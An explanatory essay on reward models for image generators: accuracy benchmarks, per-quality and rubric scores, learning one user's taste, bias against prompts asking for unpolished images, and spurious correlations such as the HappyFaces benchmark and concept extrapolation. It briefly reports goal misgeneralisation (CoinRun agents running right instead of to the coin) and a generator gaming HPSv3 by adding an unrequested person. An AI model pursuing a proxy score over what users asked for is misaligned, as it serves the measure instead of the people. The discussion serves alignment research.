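Ma and colleagues trained only on annotated pairs with at least 95% confidence in the answer. This removes careless mistakes, but it also removes the close calls needed to fit the size of the gaps between scores in the Bradley–Terry model. If everyone prefers A to B, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, however large it gets. HPSv3's gaps are very large. Its average score was 10.55 for Kolors and −0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the plain formula would give odds of nearly 50,000 to one for two pictures with those scores. The spread that HPSv3 attaches to each score would lower these odds, but the scores are still safer as a ranking than as a measure of how often people would choose one picture over another.

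### Accuracy and agreement

Researchers test a reward model on choices that they kept out of its training, and count how often the chosen image has the higher score. The highest accuracy a model can reach depends on how much people agree with one another. In Xu and colleagues' data, two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time. There are two extreme ways in which this could come about:

- Every comparison divides people 77.7% to 22.3%. Two people then agree with probability 0.777² + 0.223² = 0.653, and a perfect model, which always picks the more popular image, matches a random person's choice 77.7% of the time.
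- Everyone agrees on 30.6% of the comparisons and splits evenly on the rest. Two people again agree 65.3% of the time, but now a perfect model also gets only 65.3%.

The highest accuracy a model could reach lies somewhere between 65% and 78%. ImageReward, with an accuracy of 65.1%, predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator would have, which isn't necessarily the best possible. The researchers agreed with one another slightly more often, 71.2% of the time. Xu and colleagues took their test prompts from annotators who tended to agree with the researchers, which probably made the test easier than a random sample would have been.

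Ma and colleagues tested the main models on held-out choices from four datasets:

| Model | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 48.6% | 65.1% | 60.8% | 57.1% |
| LAION predictor | 59.9% | 76.8% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.3% | 83.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
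| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 85.4% | 72.8% | 66.8% |

Figures in different columns aren't comparable. On Pick-a-Pic, random guessing scores 56.8% rather than 50%, because a prediction gets half a point when either it or the user's answer is a tie. The LAION predictor does no better than guessing on Pick-a-Pic, but it beats ImageReward on HPDv2 without using the prompt. This is probably because HPDv2 pairs images from strong generators with images from much weaker ones, so appearance alone is often enough to predict which image people prefer.

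PickScore's 70.5% accuracy also beat the 68.0% that Kirstain and colleagues measured for human experts. They called this superhuman, but noted that the experts were their own friends and colleagues, who were predicting the choices of strangers without knowing what those strangers intended. The result shows that a model trained on half a million choices can predict a stranger's pick slightly better than another person can, but not that it understands pictures better or would beat the users at predicting their own choices.

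Annotators agreed 76.5% of the time on HPDv3, close to HPSv3's accuracy of 76.9%. Ma and colleagues reported average agreement of only 59.9% on HPDv2. If two people agreed that rarely on the test choices, no model could predict one person's choices with more than about 72% accuracy, yet HPSv3 reached 85.4% on them. Either the test labels are more consistent than individual people's choices, or the agreement figure measures something else. On ImageReward's test set, two years of larger networks and more data raised accuracy by less than two points, from 65.1% to 66.8%, which suggests that the highest achievable accuracy is nearer to 65% than to 78%.

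A model that often misjudges single pairs can still rank generators well, because many of its errors cancel out in an average over thousands of pictures. Ma and colleagues compared reward models' rankings of generators with people's rankings. The correlation was 0.94 for HPSv3 and 0.77 for ImageReward, where 1 would mean the same order, and 0.30 for unmodified CLIP.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

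*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that asks for two boats on a river. One picture is more beautiful, and the other matches the prompt better. A single score has to rank one above the other, but it doesn't show which quality decided the ranking, and a user who cares more about the other quality can't reverse it.

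The training data for a model called MPS came from 170 annotators, who judged pairs of images on looks, detail, match with the prompt and overall quality. Detail included errors such as distorted hands and blurred objects. Three people judged each of the 918,315 pairs. MPS takes the criterion being judged as a third input, alongside the prompt and the image. Each criterion has its own list of words, such as "face", "hands" and "limbs" for detail, and the model ignores the parts of the prompt that have little to do with those words.

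PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward agreed with the annotators about which image had better detail only 57% to 62% of the time, whereas MPS agreed 85% of the time. The comparison was uneven because the older models weren't trained to judge detail, but it does show that an overall score is a poor guide to detail. Even a PickScore-style model that Zhang and colleagues trained on their own data agreed only 57% of the time. The gap was much smaller for overall preference, where MPS agreed 74% of the time and the PickScore-style model 71%. Separate scores are mainly useful to people who want to know about individual qualities or weigh them differently.

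An overall score can favor images that are worse on a quality people care about. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports results from MJ-Bench, a public test that includes choosing the safer of two images. Leaving out ties, PickScore, ImageReward and a later version of HPSv2 gave the safer image the higher score only 39% to 42% of the time. Zhou and colleagues kept one vision-language model fixed and trained a small add-on for each quality, and the version trained for safety chose correctly 92% of the time. Their approach did less well at judging which image better matched the prompt, scoring 66% with ties left out, compared with 70% for the later HPSv2.

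Their system can also replace the single score for a given quality with a list of numbers. In the simplest case, each image gets two numbers, (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B, and the gap in the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

gap = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

This formula can represent a cycle. If the three images are arrows of length 1 from the same point, at 120 degrees to one another, the gaps from A to B, B to C and C to A are all 0.87, so each image beats the next with a probability of about 70%. If each image has a single score instead, the three gaps must add up to zero, so the closest fit gives each image a 50% chance against any other. When preferences can form a cycle, there may be no best image. A program that has to pick a winner, or train a generator towards a higher score, needs a single ranking, so Zhou and colleagues provide a version with ordinary scores for these uses.

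### Written criteria with learned weights

Separate scores show which quality a picture lacks, but they are still outputs of a network that nobody can read. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, express the criteria as sentences. A vision-language model, acting as the judge, looks at an image and its prompt and answers whether the image meets each criterion. The probability it gives to "yes" is the image's mark sⱼ on criterion j, and the total is a weighted sum:

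r(x, y) = w₁s₁(x, y) + w₂s₂(x, y) + … + w_N s_N(x, y)

This is the earlier toy model, with criteria written as sentences in place of the two unnamed features. The method learns the weights with the same loss, plus a penalty on their total size that pushes the weights of useless or redundant criteria to zero.

To find the criteria, Kao and colleagues selected 256 human comparisons and had Google's Gemini-3-Flash explain why the annotator might have preferred each winner, then turn each explanation into general criteria. After fitting the weights, they looked for comparisons where the losing picture still scored higher, asked Gemini what was missing, added the new criteria and fitted the weights again. They kept only criteria with positive weights, so meeting one could never lower a picture's score. This restriction also made the predictions slightly more accurate.

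More human judgement went into the method than the figure of 256 reflects. An existing reward model helped to pick the comparisons, and both the rule-writer and the judge had already been trained on vast amounts of text and images. Still, anyone can read the finished rules and delete or reweight a bad one without retraining a network.

How well the rules work depends on the test. On MMRB2, a late-2025 benchmark that neither method had trained on, the rules reached 62.5% accuracy with a small open judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3. On HPSv3's own test data, the rules reached 63.9% and HPSv3 74.0%. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the rules reached 71.4% on MMRB2. But Gemini-3-Flash got 70.8% without any rules when Kao and colleagues showed it both images and asked which was better, so most of the accuracy came from the judge.

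The rules make more difference when the judge scores each image separately, without seeing the other. Without rules, Gemini-3-Flash often gave both images in a pair the same score. It ranked only 36.6% of the MMRB2 pairs correctly, or 62.1% if a tie counts as half correct.

Kao and colleagues illustrate the value of separate marks with a prompt for a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. A generator trained to raise its HPSv3 score added a person nobody had asked for, and HPSv3 still scored the picture highly. The picture got good marks on the written criteria for visual quality but poor marks on those for the details of the prompt. The total is still a weighted sum, so high marks for lighting can offset a missing snowball unless someone checks the separate marks or sets a minimum for each.

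## Learning one person's taste from few comparisons

PickScore, HPSv3 and similar reward models give an image the same score for every viewer, but someone using an image generator wants images that she likes. She may make a few dozen comparisons before she loses patience. Whether those are enough to learn her taste depends on how much of it she shares with other people and on what the system assumes about the rest.

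### How far people share a taste

Vessel and Rubin (2010), in *Beauty and the beholder*, had people choose between pictures, some of real scenes and others abstract images made for the experiment. They correlated the preferences of every pair of participants. Chamberlain's (2022) review of the field, *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, gives the agreement as 46% for real scenes and 20% for abstract images. Because these are correlations, 0% would mean that one person's choices don't help predict another's. For both kinds of image, each participant's preferences in the first half of the session closely matched those in the second half, so the low agreement on abstract images came from stable differences in taste rather than careless answers.

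In a 2018 follow-up with more kinds of picture, agreement was 66% for faces, 29% for natural landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for visual art, according to Chamberlain. Agreement of 8% means that two people's rankings of art are almost unrelated rather than opposed, so the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018) overstated the result when it announced that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite.

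People may agree on which images they like for reasons other than the colours and shapes. Vessel and Rubin point out that people share associations with real scenes, such as beaches with holidays, and that the abstract images in their study prompted few of these associations. Chamberlain adds that people may come to like the same things because they have seen the same things.

Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration*, tested how well a program can predict people's liking for paintings from the picture. Seven people in the laboratory each rated 1,001 paintings on a four-point scale, and 1,359 people online each rated about 60. Each painting was described by 13 features. Software computed nine of them, such as contrast in hue and the size of the largest region. People with experience in art judged the other four, including how abstract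 and how dynamic a painting looked. A weighted sum of the features predicted the ratings of people whose answers were not used to set the weights. A similar model that used only computed features and was fitted to ratings of photographs also predicted ratings of paintings.

Vessel estimates that the weighted sum explained about 20% of the variation in ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. A neural network explained 16.4%. He argues that both are near the limit of what image properties can explain, because that limit depends on how much taste people share. The limit applies to a score that is the same for everyone, so a score that weights the same properties differently for each person could exceed it.

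Iigaya and colleagues fitted separate weights to each online participant and found three clusters. The largest, with 78% of people, tended to like scenery and impressionism. Another 15% leaned towards abstract art and fields of colour, and 7% towards dynamic pictures such as cubist ones. John O'Doherty, one of the researchers, says in Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art* that the method left part of each person's taste unexplained. He suggests that this part may depend on what a painting means to someone and on their past experience, and that learning it would take a more detailed study of each individual.

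### Comparisons and dimensions

Suppose a program scores pictures for one user with a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in an embedding e:

u(y) = w₁e₁(y) + w₂e₂(y) + … + w₁₀₂₄e₁₀₂₄(y)

When she compares A with B, the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap u(A) − u(B), so her answer gives information about the weights only along the direction e(A) − e(B). A hundred comparisons test at most 100 directions. The program could change the weights by any amount in at least 924 other directions without altering the probability of any answer she gave.

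A perfect fit is no evidence that the program has learned her taste. If the 100 directions are independent, some choice of weights will reproduce any set of 100 answers, even if she chose each one by tossing a coin.

Suppose her taste is equally likely to point in any direction, and a new pair of pictures differs in a random direction. On average, the 100 tested directions account for 100/1,024 of the squared length of that difference, or about 10%. Even if the program had the exact gap for every pair she had judged, its predicted gaps for new pairs would have a correlation of only √0.098 ≈ 0.31 with her true ones. It would pick the picture she likes better about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In practice it has only her choices, not the exact gaps, so it would do worse.

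Real cases are easier than this one, because pictures vary much more in some directions than in others. Even so, most of the weights have to come from a prior, which is what the program assumes about the weights before it sees any of her answers.

One possible prior is that only a few features matter. Iigaya and colleagues had about 60 ratings from each online participant and 13 weights to fit, or nearly five ratings per weight. With so few weights, the model would fit most sets of random answers badly, so a good fit is evidence that it has captured something about the participant's taste. But if a user cares most about something outside the 13 features, such as whether a painting reminds her of home, more answers won't reveal it.

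Another prior is that she resembles other people. The program starts from the average user's weights, w̄, and minimises

(loss on her comparisons) + λ × (squared distance between w and w̄)

where λ sets how strongly the program holds on to the average. In the 924 directions that her comparisons never tested, only the penalty has any effect, so her weights stay equal to the average user's. After a few answers, her "personal" score is mostly everyone's score with a small correction. That should work well for faces, where people largely agree, and badly for art.

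### Choosing the next pair

A program can also get more from each answer by choosing its questions. For example, a slider might set how glossy a computer-rendered teapot looks, and a user's liking might rise to a peak and then fall as the gloss increases. After she compares two settings, the program can discard every setting beyond the one she rejected. If it spaces the settings well, each comparison cuts the remaining range to about 62% of its length, and ten comparisons narrow it to less than 1% of the original. But an early mistake can discard the best setting, and near the peak the two teapots look so alike that her answers become nearly random.

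With many settings to adjust, the program needs a model of what she might like. An influential method from 2007, by Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, takes a user's choices between options and learns a continuous score from them. It picks the next question by expected improvement, which is the average amount by which an option would beat the best one so far, counting it as zero when the option turns out worse:

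EI(y) = E[max(0, u(y) − u_best)]

Suppose the best picture so far scores 1.0. The model estimates picture A's score at 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and picture B's at 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, A's expected improvement is 0.008 and B's is 0.158. The program shows the user B, although A has the higher estimated score, because B has a real chance of being much better than any picture so far.

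The method asks fewer questions because it doesn't try to model a user's whole valuation accurately. Brochu and colleagues argue that doing so would take needless effort when the user only wants one good result. They report that their algorithm works well compared with related active-learning methods, and they built it into a tool that helps digital artists set the appearance of materials. The artist gets a good setting, but the program learns little about pictures far from that setting, so it may have to start again on the next job.

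Showing more pictures at a time also helps. A user who picks the best of nine in effect makes eight comparisons with one click, though these give the program less information than eight separate choices would, because they all share the same winner.

### Mixtures of shared tastes

Chen and Rege (2024), in *PAL*, fill the gap with other people's choices, but without assuming that everyone resembles one average user. They use an ideal-point model, in which each person has a favourite position in a space of pictures and prefers whichever picture is closer to it. If f(y) is the position of picture y and a is her ideal point, the score is

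u(y) = −|f(y) − a|²

An ideal point can represent that someone likes a moderate amount of colour, and also that more is always better or always worse, whereas a weighted sum can represent only the latter two.

The people in the training data share the same space, and a mixture model describes how they differ using a few common types, or prototypes. In the simplest version, a new user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes. Suppose one axis measures how vivid a picture is, with a muted prototype at 1 and a vivid one at 3. A user with a weight of 0.25 on the muted prototype and 0.75 on the vivid one has her ideal at 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5. If a picture's score is the negative of its squared distance from her ideal, pictures at 2 and 3.5 score −0.25 and −1, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives her a 68% chance of choosing the one at 2.

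With three prototypes whose weights add up to 1, two numbers describe a new user's taste, however many dimensions the space has, and a handful of comparisons is enough to estimate them. But this assumes that her ideal point lies between the prototypes. If she likes something that none of them includes, more comparisons will only find the mixture closest to her taste.

Chen and Rege report that PAL can adapt to new users from a few examples and that its accuracy on Pick-a-Pic is competitive with strong baselines, which is a weaker claim than beating them. It may be hard to show a gain on Pick-a-Pic because users judged pictures for their own prompts, which mixes differences in taste with differences in what they asked for.

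### Comments instead of comparisons

A comparison between two images gives at most one bit of information, while a word chosen from 1,000 equally likely ones gives about ten. *ViPer* (2024), an early system for personalising image generators, uses this by learning from people's written comments on images. It turns the comments into lists of the visual qualities a user likes and dislikes, then steers the generator with both lists, so she doesn't have to mention these qualities in her prompts.

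One user's list had 24 likes, including "Eerie", "Soft Brushstrokes", "Chiaroscuro Lighting" and "Desaturated". The 18 dislikes included "Cheerful Colors", "Anime", "Minimalism" and "Pixel Art". Many entries overlap. Someone who lists bright, colourful and vibrant pictures as dislikes has expressed one preference three times. Still, a pretrained network already links these words to visible features, so the user doesn't have to demonstrate each one through choices.

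In one example from the ViPer paper, a user ranked pictures from several systems for each prompt and consistently put ViPer's above the others. This is encouraging, but we can't judge from one user's rankings how large the benefit is for most people.

People also can't put all of their taste into words. They often recognise a good picture without being able to say what makes it good, and commenting on particular pictures reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A fixed list of preferences also doesn't account for what a picture is for. A user who likes eerie, desaturated pictures may want something else for her nephew's birthday card.

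More recent work trains part of the generator for each user or gives users direct controls. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe an example of each in *Position*, a paper that criticises training on average taste. Jin and Chua (2025) proposed giving each user a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared generator. AttriCtrl (2026) lets people set qualities such as brightness and detail. Adapters bring back the problem of having too few comparisons for the number of dimensions, because even a small adapter usually has far more weights than a user will give answers. Direct controls avoid this problem, but only for the qualities that the designers included.

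### Averaging over users

A single score for everyone has to settle disagreements between users somehow. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer vivid pictures and 40% strongly prefer muted ones. For two pictures that differ only in colour, a vivid fan's scores favour the vivid one by 0.5 points, and a muted fan's scores favour the muted one by 3 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, vivid fans choose the vivid picture 62% of the time and muted fans 5% of the time. The share of all choices that go to the vivid picture is

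0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.05 ≈ 0.39

A reward model trained on everyone's choices therefore scores the muted picture 0.44 points higher and recommends it, although most users slightly prefer the vivid one.

Suppose the vivid fans still care only slightly, but the colour difference is so obvious that everyone picks their favourite every time. The vivid picture gets 60% of the choices and a score 0.41 points higher. A program that always selects the highest score will show vivid pictures to everybody, and 40% of users will keep getting ones they strongly dislike. Collecting more comparisons would only make the 60% estimate more precise. People's feelings are as strong as in the previous case, and the recommendation changes only because the vivid fans choose more consistently.

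If a moderately colourful picture is added, it can win even though it is nobody's favourite. Suppose each group picks its favourite over the moderate picture only 60% of the time, but picks the moderate picture over the opposite extreme 95% of the time. Across all users, the moderate picture then wins 62% of choices against the vivid one and 73% against the muted one. Guo and colleagues report that the developers of the image generator Flux Krea complained that averaging people's values leads to compromises of this kind. The developers trained their generator on their own team's taste instead.

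A compromise is sensible when one picture has to serve everyone, as with a poster in a station. A generator can give each user a different picture, so it only needs to find out which group she belongs to. In the first example, where vivid fans choose the muted picture 38% of the time, suppose a new user picks the muted picture in three separate pairs. The probability that she is a muted fan rises from 40% to

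(0.4 × 0.95³) / (0.4 × 0.95³ + 0.6 × 0.38³) ≈ 91%

Three answers are enough here because there are only two possibilities and the program already knows what each group likes.

### Prompts that ask for ugliness

Users sometimes ask in the prompt for something most people would not want. Guo and colleagues tested whether reward models favour images that follow such requests. They had a language model rewrite 300 captions of everyday photographs to ask for qualities that people usually rate poorly, such as clashing colours, poor lighting or negative emotion. Image generators then made one picture from each original caption and another from the rewritten one. The researchers checked which picture each reward model scored higher when given the rewritten prompt.

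In one example, the prompt asked for a poorly lit picture full of noise. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture that complied and 11.56 to the clean one. The researchers used a large vision-language model to decide which picture really fitted each prompt better, and left out ties:

| Model | Chose the better-fitting picture |
|---|---|
| BLIP, without preference training | 96.5% |
| CLIP, without preference training | 91.3% |
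| GPT-5-Chat, a general-purpose model | 85.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

Developers built several of these reward models from CLIP and BLIP, so a failure to understand the prompts can't explain the low scores. But the bias varies a lot between models. PickScore did as well as GPT-5-Chat, while HPSv3, the most accurate of these reward models on ordinary comparisons, did worse than chance. The right answer was usually the less polished picture, so any model that gives little weight to polish has an advantage on this test. A model also produced the answer key, although its judgements agreed strongly with people's in a check (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

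A test of facial expressions used pictures that differed less from each other. The researchers generated pictures of happy people, edited them to make the people look angry, afraid or sad, and used prompts that specified the negative emotion. HPSv3 gave the picture that matched the prompt the higher score in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95%. Editing may have slightly damaged the pictures, which would justify lower scores, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

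The evidence from famous art is weaker because it compares scores from different prompts, which aren't comparable. HPSv3 gives Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI images often get 10 to 15. A fairer test paired each of 2,928 photographs that had deliberate blur, grain or similar effects with a clean AI-made picture of the same subject. HPSv3 scored both images using a prompt that asked for the effect, and the clean picture scored 5.9 points higher on average. Part of that gap could still come from a preference for AI-made images over photographs.

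HPSv3's training data probably explains this. Its annotators judged how images looked as well as how closely they matched the prompt, and Guo and colleagues argue that training only on clear-cut pairs discards the disagreements that would reveal unconventional tastes. The users whose choices trained PickScore were judging images for their own prompts, so they had more reason to care whether they got what they asked for.

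A related bias affects portraits. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that reward models trained on human preferences tend to score attractive faces higher whatever the caption, and even without one. Unmodified CLIP did not show this bias, which suggests that it came from the people who judged the images. ImageReward was less affected, perhaps because its instructions to annotators put the least weight on personal taste. Averaging over more people is unlikely to help, because it cancels out differences in taste, and people agree most about faces. A user who asks for a tired, ordinary-looking nurse therefore wants a face that goes against nearly everyone else's preference.

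These models can be defended on the grounds that blur or poor lighting is usually a mistake, and pleasing the majority does seem a sensible default for users who express no view. But when a user explicitly asks for a gloomy picture, her request is the easiest information about her taste that a system will ever get, and a score that overrides it serves her worse than one that had never learned what most people like. Guo and colleagues reply to this defence that serving unusual requests takes nothing away from other users, and point out that Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image already make both polished and deliberately unattractive pictures well. People's ratings of 1,200 generated images in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) also give some grounds for optimism. Among the pictures of women, those made from prompts with negative descriptions matched their prompts best, which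 the researchers had not expected.

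## What the comparisons leave undetermined

A hundred answers from one user are too few to test most of a score's weights. Half a million comparisons can also leave weights untested if two features always occur together in the images people judged. Suppose every picture with warm light in a dataset is also in sharp focus. People may choose these pictures every time, but we can't tell from their choices whether they like the light or the focus, and more choices between the same kinds of picture won't help. The difference matters when a generator produces a warm picture that is out of focus.

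### Smiling faces marked HAPPY

The AI safety company Aligned AI deliberately built this problem into HappyFaces, a set of images it introduced in the post *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image shows a face with a word written on it. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word HAPPY and every other face has the word SAD, so a program that learns from these labels could be learning to recognise either the expressions or the words.

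HappyFaces is about labels rather than preferences, but a reward model would run into the same ambiguity. Suppose people compare the labelled images and choose the happy one 95% of the time. Let smile be 1 for a smiling face and 0 otherwise, let text be 1 for HAPPY and 0 for SAD, and let the score be

r = a × smile + b × text

Every comparison sets an image that scores a + b against one that scores 0. Any weights with a + b = 3 therefore fit the choices equally well, but they disagree about images in which the face and the word conflict:

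| Weights (a, b) | Smiling, HAPPY | Smiling, SAD | Not smiling, HAPPY | Chance of choosing smiling SAD over unsmiling HAPPY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5% |
| (5, −2) | 3 | 5 | −2 | 99.9% |

More comparisons of the same kind measure a + b more precisely but give no information about a − b. Even one comparison between the two conflicting images would give some information about a − b.

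Training still has to arrive at some pair of weights. If both start at zero, each step moves them in the direction of the difference between the two images' features, which is (1, 1), so they rise together to 1.5 each. But if large printed letters register three times as strongly in the network as a smile, the text feature is 3 instead of 1. The text weight then grows three times as fast and multiplies a feature three times as large, so the word accounts for nine tenths of the difference in score between the two images. The model would prefer an unsmiling face marked HAPPY to a smiling one marked SAD about 92% of the time, although nobody expressed that preference.

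Neural networks seem to favour some rules over others. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model meant to detect collapsed lungs that had instead learned to detect chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) tested two methods designed to find several different rules for the same labels, and found that even these produced rules that suit the network's existing biases.

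Most real correlations have exceptions. If 1 in 1,000 of half a million comparisons paired a smiling SAD face with an unsmiling HAPPY one, the data would contain 500 direct measurements of a − b, which is plenty for a model with two weights. A large network may still make poor use of the exceptions. In the Waterbirds image dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary training classified 84.7% of the test birds correctly on average, but only 51.1% for the worst combination of bird and background.

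Ties can also separate the features. If people judge a smiling face marked HAPPY and a smiling face marked SAD equally good, the loss is lowest when b = 0, and all the weight moves to the smile. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) proposes a way to choose which ties to train on. In its experiments, a smaller set of selected ties gave higher accuracy than randomly sampled ones when a misleading correlation reversed. The experiments used controlled settings and assumed that a pool of reliable ties already existed, but in practice someone has to think of showing people two faces that differ only in the word.

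### Learning both rules

In the HappyFaces benchmark, a program has to learn both rules without any hint about what they are. It gets the labelled images and an unlabelled set containing all four combinations of face and word, and it must produce one classifier for expressions and another for text. The share of unlabelled images in which face and word conflict is the mix rate, and the task is harder when the mix rate is low.

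Aligned AI's best result at a mix rate of 10% was 0.925, where 1 is perfect. Its best average over mix rates from 0% to 30% was 0.903. These scores are less impressive than they look, because mostly random behaviour can score 0.75. Two copies of a program that reads only the text would also score 0.75, by getting every word and half of the expressions right. The company compared its method with DivDis, an algorithm from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) that works best when about half of the unlabelled images conflict. It had not yet published its own method, so readers could not check how it got these results.

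Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, sees this task as a small case of what he calls concept extrapolation. Franklin and colleagues, who include Armstrong, explain the idea using the concept of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart always came with permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it. A police robot using the old definition would count the patient as dead and arrest the surgeon. When correlated features stop occurring together, the old concept no longer clearly applies, which Franklin and colleagues call model splintering. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

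For images, the procedure is to keep several rules that fit the labels, find images on which they disagree, and ask a person which rule is right. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman tested this in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* by recreating an apocryphal story about a Pentagon tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather. They trained a CLIP-based classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. It separated the training pictures perfectly, but on less biased pictures it often mistook bright forests for tanks. Their program then found a second rule that also fitted the labels. They looked at the two pictures on which the rules disagreed most, one in each direction, and could tell from these that the second rule was right.

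Daniels and colleagues' paper describes a method called ACE, which starts with two classifiers that both learn from the labelled images. Suppose that for one unlabelled image, the first gives "happy" a probability of 60% and the second gives it 30%. The probability that the first would answer "happy" and the second "sad" is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The program calculates this probability, and that of the opposite disagreement, for every unlabelled image and picks the images with the highest values. It then trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently about those images while still fitting the labels, so that small accidental differences between them grow into two distinct rules.

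The user has to set the minimum share of unlabelled images on which ACE's rules should conflict. Across six datasets, none of them HappyFaces, ACE with a minimum of 10% beat the alternatives when the rules conflicted on exactly 10% of the images. With a minimum of 50%, it beat them when the rules conflicted on at least half the images, but did poorly when they conflicted on fewer. On Waterbirds, the 50% setting raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 92.8% and accuracy for the worst combination from 51.1% to 70.9%. *CoinRun* (2023) had earlier applied ACE to a video game in which agents learn to run to the right instead of to the coin, and called success in one test environment "a good start".

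ACE assumes that the unlabelled images contain at least as many conflicts as the user specified, that the rule people want is among those training finds, and that somebody can recognise it from a few labelled examples. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure for estimating the share of conflicts is somewhat ad hoc, and they set its threshold knowing the test results. They also warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

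### Which rules to keep

The labelled images don't determine how many rules there are to find. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes images with one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every stroke of every digit also predicts the label, so there are hundreds of possible rules. Armstrong says the unlabelled images show which distinctions matter. If they include a zero above a one, the program has to tell top from bottom, while digits made from half a zero and half a one would require other distinctions.

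Daniel Filan, the interviewer, raised a harder case. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, reaches a new record length almost every day. A system that has learned to want a high bank balance could keep wanting one as the chain grows, or could start wanting a low balance once the chain reaches a certain length. Both rules fit everything observed so far. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore such reversals unless there is evidence for them, just as people do when they predict ordinary events. When Filan asked how a programmer would specify this, Armstrong suggested favouring simple rules and rules that match people's views about how their own preferences should behave. These suggestions are reasonable, but they are a prior that has to come from somewhere other than the comparisons.

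Readers of the HappyFaces post doubted that the benchmark tested the right skill. One thought it was mostly a clustering problem, because a program could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, use the labelled images to identify two of them, and build both classifiers from there. Another asked what would stop a contestant from cropping the images so that one classifier saw only faces and the other only words. The reply was that this would be cheating, because the contestant would be using her own knowledge of the features. A commenter objected that anyone buying a safety system would want its engineers to use all the knowledge they had. Aligned AI agreed, and said the benchmark was a toy model for catching unexpected splits in systems already in use.

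The commenter's point is strong for image preferences. Engineers already know that the more polished of two images may fit the prompt less well, and they can collect comparisons of such pairs. A method like ACE would be more useful for features that nobody had thought of.

Asking a person is also less central to Armstrong's approach than the benchmark suggests. He told AXRP that it is a stopgap for current systems, and that the harder problem is getting the right rule among the candidates. He also suggested that a system could be conservative and combine the candidates. In the HappyFaces example, a conservative program would choose a smiling face marked HAPPY, because that image scores 3 under every rule in the table. Armstrong admits that combining works badly when two candidates are exact opposites.

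Armstrong's recent posts call the broader project value generalisation. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) plans rigorous solutions to three parts of the problem, with demonstrations on toy cases and public benchmarks. A system would have to detect that a situation is new in a way that matters, work out which concepts bear on it, and extend people's values to it with less and less human help. The post also treats several well-known failures as failures to generalise. For example, a measure that stops working once it becomes a target has failed to generalise from the setting where someone defined it to the one where a system pursues it.

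Armstrong thinks values need special treatment because a system can test its factual beliefs against the world, but no test shows what people would value in a situation nobody has faced. One reader asked how anyone would verify that a system had generalised values correctly. The reply was that a good theory of generalisation would make this testable and partly provable, which assumes the research will succeed.

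### Directions the data cover

The statistical theory of learning from comparisons makes the HappyFaces problem precise. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true score is a weighted sum of d known features and that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Write φ(y) for the features of image y, θ* for the true weights, and θ̂ for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. With n comparisons, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

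‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ))/n)

where C is a constant. A hundred times as many comparisons reduce the bound to about a tenth.

The subscript Σ shows how the theorem measures the error. The square of the left side is the average, over all the comparisons, of

[(θ̂ − θ*) · (φ(A) − φ(B))]²

The error in the theorem is the squared error in the score gap between two images that people compared, so the estimate is good only in the directions that the data cover. In the labelled HappyFaces images, φ(A) − φ(B) is always (1, 1). If a is too high by 10 and b is too low by 10, the errors cancel in every comparison and the total error is zero.

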